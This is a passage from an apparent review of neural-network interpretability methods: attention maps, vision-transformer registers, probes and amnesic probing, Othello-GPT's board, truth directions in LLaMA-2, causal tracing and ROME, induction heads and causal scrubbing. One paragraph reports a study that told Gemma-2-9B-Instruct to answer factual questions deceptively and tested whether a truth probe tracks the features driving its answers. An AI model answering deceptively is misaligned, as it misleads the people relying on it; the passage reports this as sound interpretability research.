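Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran their own experiments, first forcing all the attention weights to be equal. This barely affected performance on the two news tasks, so those tasks could not show whether attention explains anything. On four other tasks, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. They succeeded, although the attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they used each network's attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes every word in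 isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights (1 is perfect), 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's. The second network's weights were also much worse than the originals on two of the other three tasks.

They rightly take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. But the second network scored 0.905 on the film reviews, matching the original, even though the simpler model did worse with its attention map than with no guidance. An accurate network can therefore have an uninformative attention map. This network was built to mislead, like the unit whose optimized image shows a donut, so it does not show how often ordinary training produces the same result.

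*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested ordinary networks by ablation. The classifiers assigned topics to questions from Yahoo Answers and ratings to reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The researchers set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the answer changed. In one group of models, which attended to sentences, neither removing the top sentence nor removing a random one changed the answer for 84% to 90% of documents. When only one of the two removals changed the answer, it was usually the removal of the top sentence.

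The researchers then removed items in order of importance until the answer changed. Ranking items by attention usually changed the answer after fewer removals than a random order, and ranking them by gradients took fewer still. In every model with a layer that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

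Without a layer that mixes information between words, answers changed after far fewer removals, and attention was generally at least as good a guide as gradients. Jain and Wallace similarly found correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks when they replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately. Mixing is therefore a large part of the problem. The map shows a weight on the word "waste", but the network applies that weight to a hidden state that may contain information from the whole review.

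Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which fits all three sets of experiments. According to a later overview of the debate (2022), cited in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

### Heads that seem to know grammar

A map of one head's attention over many sentences suggests what role the head plays, and a claim about that role is easier to check. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Clark and colleagues treated the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation, and compared these predictions with annotated newspaper text. Their baseline always predicted the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

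| Relation | Best head (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to its determiner ("the") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb to its direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Verb to its subject | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun to a noun that modifies it | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The first two heads clearly track something grammatical. The head for modifying nouns does no better than always guessing the next word, although a few well-chosen sentences would make it look as impressive as the other two. These figures show where the heads attend, but not whether BERT needs them.

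In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested how much models depend on individual attention heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero. In an English-to-French translation model, they removed each of the 96 heads in the part that reads the English sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and four of those improved it. In most layers of this model and of BERT, a single head was enough if the rest of the network stayed intact.

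Removing heads throughout the network did more damage. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss, but performance then fell sharply. Many heads must therefore have looked unnecessary on their own only because others could compensate for their loss. The translation model depended most on the heads linking the French output to the English input. Reducing the last layer of these to its single best head lowered the model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by more than 13 points from about 36.

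Michel and colleagues did not sort heads by role, so their results don't show whether the heads with a visible role were the important ones. They also tested BERT on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and BERT might not need the direct-object head for that task even if it needs it for others.

In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues studied the roles of attention heads in translation models. Their method, as Kadem and Zheng describe it, gives each head a learnable on-off switch and trains the model to rely on fewer heads. The paper's title states its conclusion: "Specialized Heads Do the Heavy Lifting, the Rest Can Be Pruned." This supports the roles inferred from attention maps, though training with switches may change what the remaining heads do. Later work on induction heads and name-mover heads describes a head's role by what it copies as well as where it attends.

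### Bright spots in empty backgrounds

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It also adds a summary token, whose final state represents the whole image. Researchers often map the attention from this token to the patches. In DINO, an early model of this kind, the maps outlined objects neatly, but in its successor, DINOv2, they had bright spots in patches of plain background.

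In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens had activations roughly ten times larger than the rest, mostly where a patch resembled its neighbours. Simple classifiers trained on these tokens were worse than those trained on ordinary tokens at recovering the patch's position and pixels, but much better at identifying the image. On a set of car photographs, accuracy was 85.2% with one large-activation token and 10.8% with an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network was reusing the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

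If so, giving the network somewhere else to store it should make the spots disappear. The team retrained three kinds of vision transformer with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The unusually large patch tokens disappeared in all three. Adding registers to DINOv2 also improved the results of a program that uses the network's features to find objects without labels, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. The program did slightly worse when registers were added to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

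Retraining produces a different network, so Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in existing networks in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In OpenCLIP, they traced the spots to about ten neurons. They could move a spot to any patch, or arrange several in the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' highest activation to the chosen patches and setting it to zero elsewhere. The same edit to random neurons had little effect, even with equally high activations. Moving the spots into a blank extra token cleaned up the map without retraining. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs the large activations, but they can be outside the image.

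This need does not prove that the tokens store anything, because they might instead act as a constant that attention requires, much as the separator does in the example above. Some of Jiang and colleagues' results fit this alternative. Spreading the activations over five blank tokens instead of one made almost no difference to the tokens' contribution to the last attention layer.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, provide the best evidence for storage. In the last attention layer of DINOv2 models with registers, they let the summary token attend only to the patches or only to the registers. In the largest model, the registers alone reproduced the similarities and differences between images better than the patches alone did. Registers that held the same values for every image could not do this. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel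 (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, also found image-specific content in the registers. They trained a separate network to rebuild images from DINOv2's tokens. When they swapped in registers from a recoloured copy of an image, the rebuilt colours shifted towards the copy's. This shows that the registers contain colour information, but not that DINOv2 uses it.

The account fits some models better than others. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model. They also found unusually large tokens in some small models, although Darcet and colleagues had linked such tokens to model size. In PVT, a design that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, the large tokens were worse than ordinary ones for identifying the image. Some bright spots in attention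 maps did not coincide with large tokens, so the two need separate explanations.

In Lappe and Giese's experiment, the patches alone almost perfectly reproduced the summary token's output in the two smaller DINOv2 models, so a cleaned-up map of attention to patches is a fair guide to what the last layer uses. In the two larger models, the patches no longer matched the output this closely. For one image, the patch contribution was almost unrelated to the total (a cosine similarity of −0.009), although the map looked cleaner than the spotted original. The information in the registers must have come from the image at some earlier layer, but the last layer's map does not show which parts of the image it came from.

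### How researchers use the maps now

Recent work uses attention maps partly as tools for other tasks. Jiang and colleagues convert them into outlines of objects and compare these with outlines drawn by people. Moving the spots into a blank token raised OpenCLIP's overlap with the human outlines from 34.7% to 40.0%. Matching human outlines is a reasonable test of a tool for finding objects, but it measures whether a map is plausible rather than faithful.

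Jiang and colleagues also use the maps to diagnose a model that answers questions about images. When someone asked about "the man closest to us", the cleaned map showed the model attending to the wrong place. This is a useful lead, but they did not test it, for example by hiding the highlighted area and asking again. For language models, Kadem and Zheng recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and interventions on attention heads to test them.

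Jiang and colleagues used the neurons behind the spots to make CLIP less vulnerable to misleading text in photographs, such as text that makes it classify an apple as an iPod. A large token loses the content of its own patch, so they moved the spots onto the text. The share of images that CLIP misclassified because of the text fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text.

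| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Attention weights show which words a text classifier relies on | Revised: a noisy guide, better when no earlier layer mixes the words |
| Very different weights would change the prediction | Refuted for many texts; held for patients judged diabetic |
| BERT's attention to separators has little effect on its output | Confirmed for small changes to the weights |
| BERT depends on its direct-object and determiner heads | Untested, though the heads do track those relations |
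| Transformers need most of their heads | Refuted for heads removed singly; revised for groups |
| Bright spots in vision transformers are storage | Revised: supported in the largest DINOv2 model, but not in every design |
| A few neurons determine where the spots appear | Confirmed in OpenCLIP and DINOv2 |
| A map cleaned by registers shows which patches the output draws on | Confirmed for small DINOv2 models; refuted for large ones |

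## Information that is present and information that is used

Drexlin and colleagues found colour information in DINOv2's registers but did not show that the network uses it. The same limitation applies whenever researchers read a property out of a network's activations. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations alone. If the probe is accurate, the information is present. This test is easy to pass, because a sentence largely determines which of its words are nouns, so any layer that preserves the sentence also preserves that information. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

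### What the probe can learn by itself

A powerful probe can memorize a tag for every word and score well even if the network has learned nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorizing them. The figures below are for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

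| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large neural network probe could have achieved nearly all of its score by memorizing words. The control can also change which layer appears to represent grammar better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the difference in accuracy between real and random tags was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

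*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in the control task are unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. A high score on random tags therefore shows that a probe can memorize, but not that it memorized when predicting the real tags.

Another control is to apply the same probe to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a probe partly predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of a BERT model that had never been trained. Both controls help show what training added to the activations, but neither tests whether the network uses it.

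### Removing a property

If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, erasing that information should make its predictions worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

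"Amnesic Probing" edited BERT's final representations, just before the model predicts a word. In the main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right about 94% of the time before any information was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
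| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information, by contrast, did far more damage than the random control. When the researchers supplied the 45 tags separately and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, which suggests that the loss of the tags caused most of the damage.

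The paper also concludes that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the control hardly supports this. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations. Removing the directions that carried the relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, and removing the same number at random lowered it by 82.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09. But with six cases, a correlation would have to be near 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation. Even the phrase-boundary result depends on the task. When BERT could not see the word, as in most of its training, it seems to have made some small use of information about where phrases end, since removing that information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions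 lowered it to 57.3%.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. The model was not given the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that opened on square C5, about a quarter of the possible games, predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorized games.

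The researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer but more than 25% when applied to an untrained network, so they were evidently not computing the board from the moves by themselves.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They repeated the edit in later layers because those layers also use unedited activations. Changing a square changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had N legal moves, the researchers compared those moves with the model's top N predictions and counted both missing and illegal moves. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average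 fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the edit was not just causing the model to reproduce a familiar game.

Li and colleagues also used these edits to draw a saliency map of the board, colouring each square by how much the probability of a move changed when they edited the model's representation of that square. For the model trained on random games, the map highlighted almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Their three-dimensional plot of the probe weights is weaker evidence. The weights for neighbouring squares form a recognizable grid, but a jumbled version of the grid also appears for an untrained network.

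### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", accuracy was about 75%. They attributed Li and colleagues' earlier conclusion, that the board representation was essentially nonlinear, to the choice of labels.

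A little algebra shows why this matters. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour = m × t,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read m directly, but no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself, which is how the original probes recovered the colours.

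The new labels also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer instead of adjusting activations repeatedly. This worked about as well as the earlier method, reducing the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Othello-GPT computes the board before deriving the legal moves for only part of the game. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the right list of moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits, including simpler ones that suffice when few squares are empty.

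Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They regard this as much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The result makes the finding more general, but high recovery accuracy is evidence only that information about the board is present in a model. The editing experiments on Othello-GPT are still the best evidence that a model uses that information.

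### True and false statements in two clusters

Researchers can also plot activations directly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and plotting only the first two reduces thousands of dimensions to two. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made these plots for simple statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. True and false statements formed separate clusters in the LLaMA-2 language models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters.

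They had used activation patching to choose what to plot. They prompted the model to label the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and copied in activations, one at a time, from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Activations at the end of the statement strongly affected the answer, so they were a reasonable place to look for a representation of truth.

The clusters could also arise because the model tracks how likely the text is, or whether two names are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. Some of the plots gave reason for concern. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, statements about cities separated along one axis and their negations along a roughly perpendicular one. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in that model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

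Probes transferred to new kinds of statement, which supported the idea of a general truth direction. In both larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The likelihood of the text could not fully explain this transfer. Among negated translations, true statements tend to be unlikely text (the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89 for the largest model), and probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance on some datasets with this pattern.

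Marks and Tegmark then tried to make the model treat false statements as true by adding a probe's direction to its activations, and the reverse by subtracting it. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as a genuinely true one, or vice versa. They compared logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, with simply subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. All the statements they tried to flip were Spanish translations. The results for the 13-billion model include these:

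| Training statements | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
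| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The third row shows that a model can contain information without using it much. The probe classified the translations almost perfectly, but its direction had little influence on the model's statements about them.

In the last row, a direction derived from likely text, with no factual statements involved, had a substantial effect, which Marks and Tegmark acknowledge is puzzling. They suggest that this is because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 for the translations. If so, the steering results cannot show which of the two the model was using. Steering negated statements, where truth and likelihood diverge, would be a better test. The evidence that does separate them comes from probe accuracy, so it bears only on whether the information is present. Marks and Tegmark also say that statements this simple cannot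 distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

There is a plausible reason for a language model to learn such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts and, much later, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next.

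### Accurate probes that find unused directions

Many probes can reach the same accuracy by relying on different directions, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes, so accuracy cannot show which direction the model uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that fitting a probe for accuracy alone can favour the wrong one. If a probe predicts a number by linear regression, its weight on each principal component of the activations is

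w = c / (s + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the target, s is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Suppose that one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2, while another barely varies (0.0001) and has a covariance of only 0.001. Without regularization, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates the probe's direction. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.49 and 0.01.

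The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts about people's birth years. They copied the part of one person's activation along the probe's direction into the run for another person and checked whether the predicted decade moved accordingly. The unregularized probe had the lowest prediction error (0.07, against 0.25 for the best regularized probe), but swapping along its direction did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Swapping along the regularized probe's direction had a real effect, cutting the squared error in the predicted decade from 13.7 to 7.1, though the typical error was still more than two and a half decades.

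For Llama, Emneby and colleagues measured prediction error on the same 8,000 prompts they used to fit the probes, which makes the unregularized probe look more accurate than it is. Their toy transformer does not have this problem, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, and the best-predicting probe still found directions with almost no effect. They also chose the regularization strength based on the intervention results, so an ordinary regularized probe may do less well.

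Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the features most aligned with the probe may not be the ones that most influence the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after telling the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

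Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer reversed that answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 reversed it on 27%. Removing an equally sized set that mattered only to the probe reversed about 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Some of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The difference was also smaller on statements not used for the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Still, most of the features closest to the probe's direction were a poor guide to what the model relied on. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true".

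Low probe accuracy can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patches containing objects influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count well from such patches, but the patches no longer influenced the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing, and the original black-and-white probes of Othello-GPT are an example.

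### Where a model stores a fact

Some visualizations are themselves produced by interventions. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle", but adding noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" makes that answer less likely. The researchers then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the probability returned.

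Repeating this for every token and layer gives a heatmap of the recovered probability. On average over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Restoring MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

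Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and retrieve them as the model finishes reading the subject's name. To test this, they built ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the subject's name retrieves a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits nearly always worked, and they carried over to 96% of rephrased prompts. Edits at the last token of the subject generalized best in the middle layers, roughly where the heatmap was brightest, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation.

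Their comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing effects with editing success fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, and facts are best edited where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with a stronger tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

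Hase and colleagues found that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this cannot be the only reason tracing explained so little, because they got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried to erase facts, to strengthen them, and to make the model produce the right answer when noise was added to the subject, as in tracing. Across all these tasks, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

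The heatmap correctly showed that restoring those activations brought back the answer, and Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as informative about where a model carries factual information as it reads a prompt. But the inference that the brightest layer is the best one to edit failed. Tracing restores an activation that the model computed, while editing writes new weights that may override information from elsewhere. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) attribute successful edits of this kind to pathways that are normally dormant.

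The result also weakens the evidence that ROME seemed to provide about where facts are stored. If an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at one layer does not show that the fact was stored there. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. For many facts in GPT-J, tracing also pointed to layers outside the range that editing methods usually target.

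| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BERT uses parts of speech to predict words | Use | Confirmed |
| BERT uses phrase boundaries to predict words | Use | Refuted for its final representations when it can see the word; a slight effect when it cannot |
| BERT uses grammatical relations to predict words | Use | Unresolved: removing random directions did nearly as much damage |
| Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose legal moves | Use | Confirmed, though it seems to have other routes late in the game |
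| Othello-GPT's board representation is nonlinear | Presence | Revised: linear once the labels are "mine" and "yours" |
| Larger LLaMA-2 models have a direction that separates true from false across topics | Presence | Confirmed for simple statements |
| Such a direction affects which statements the model calls true | Use | Confirmed on translations |
| The model uses that direction to track truth and not likelihood | Use | Unresolved: the two nearly coincide in the steering test |
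| The most accurate probe finds the direction a model uses | Use | Refuted for unregularized probes in two models |
| Middle-layer MLP activations at the subject's name help to recall facts | Use | Confirmed on average |
| Middle-layer MLP weights are where the model stores a fact | Presence | Contested: edits also work in other layers |
| The layer that tracing highlights is the best one to edit | Use | Refuted |

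## Circuit diagrams and the algorithms they suggest

Causal tracing can show that a middle layer matters when GPT-2 XL recalls where the Space Needle is, but not what that layer computes or which later parts of the model use the result. A circuit diagram is a claim about both. Each box is labeled with a function and the arrows show what information passes between boxes, so the diagram, read in order, describes an algorithm.

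A claim that a network runs the algorithm suggested by a circuit diagram can fail in more ways than a claim about one unit. The components in the diagram may matter but have different functions from the ones on their labels, or components missing from the diagram may contribute much of the output. The network may also reach the same answers by a different algorithm. Removing a component tests only whether it matters, so researchers have had to devise other experiments to detect these failures.

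### Copying what came next

Suppose a language model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a text that has already mentioned the name reaches "urs" again. A good guess for the next token is "ley", because it followed "urs" before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that make this prediction. They call a head an induction head if, on repeated sequences of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one and makes that token more likely as the next output.

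In a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs, the same group had traced this behaviour to a pair of heads. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of the first "ley" carries the information "preceded by urs". At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer attends to the position with that information and copies its token, "ley".

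In their 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues make the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They define in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they measure it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. A lower loss means the model gave the actual token a higher probability.

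They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads appeared at the same time. In-context learning never improved much in one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head. Both changes could have a common cause. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

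Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. They let each attention head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A single layer can now match on the preceding token without help. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump, though large models might still rely on other mechanisms as well.

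They also removed heads one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They considered the evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run the experiment on their largest models. For those, they gave examples of heads that meet the copying definition and also do something more abstract. One head attended to the matching words while translating between English, French and German.

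Later ablations broadly support a causal role for induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing only the strongest induction head from small models had a significant effect on copying in three of them, but little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more, so even copying does not depend on attention alone.

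### Testing the arrows

None of these ablations shows that an induction head works as the two-head diagram describes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing that kind of claim. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. Suppose someone claims that component A's activation depends only on whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all permitted swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

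Redwood's researchers applied the method to a two-layer model in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They used ordinary web text, cut off at tokens after which copying tends to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. A hypothesis that leaves the loss at L after scrubbing therefore recovers

(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

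of the heads' contribution. The researchers started with the standard diagram, in which the induction head's keys come only from the previous-token head, while its queries and values come directly from the tokens. Tested separately, these claims recovered 79% (keys), 51% (queries) and 90% (values). Tested together, they recovered 35%.

| Hypothesis | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard two-head diagram | 35 |
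| Also allow the average effect of other first-layer heads on the current and previous token | 62 |
| Also allow matching on the last three tokens | 76 |
| Also leave the previous-token head, and three heads that attend to copies of the current token, unscrubbed | 91 |
| As for 76%, but treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86 |
| Also allow for some cases where the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 89 |

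The 91% hypothesis recovers the most partly because it exempts four heads from the test. The 86% and 89% versions are more informative because they specify what those heads contribute.

The standard diagram is therefore badly incomplete for this model. When Redwood's researchers asked some of Olsson's co-authors to guess how much it would recover, their guesses were roughly right, so at least some of them already regarded it as a simplification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model. That can be true of copying a repeated sequence even if the model uses much more than those heads to predict real text.

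It is hard to know how high a score should be. One of the method's developers later wrote that a score of 95% would have made the explanation seem basically correct, but that they did not know how to interpret much lower ones. A high score does not prove a hypothesis correct. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing cannot show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can also score well because it omits components that normally work against the behaviour.

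### Copying text and learning from examples

"In-context learning" also often refers to a model's ability to solve a new case after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether induction heads are responsible for this ability too. The alternative was function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task itself, such as "give the opposite".

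To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then set one head's output to its average over intact prompts for that task and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. This method is itself a causal test, whereas their score for induction heads measures only where a head attends.

Researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on prompts with ten examples. Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads, but this comparison is confounded because removing many induction heads also removed function-vector heads. Few heads were among the top 2% for both scores, but the top function-vector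 heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, provided they kept the top function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did substantial damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

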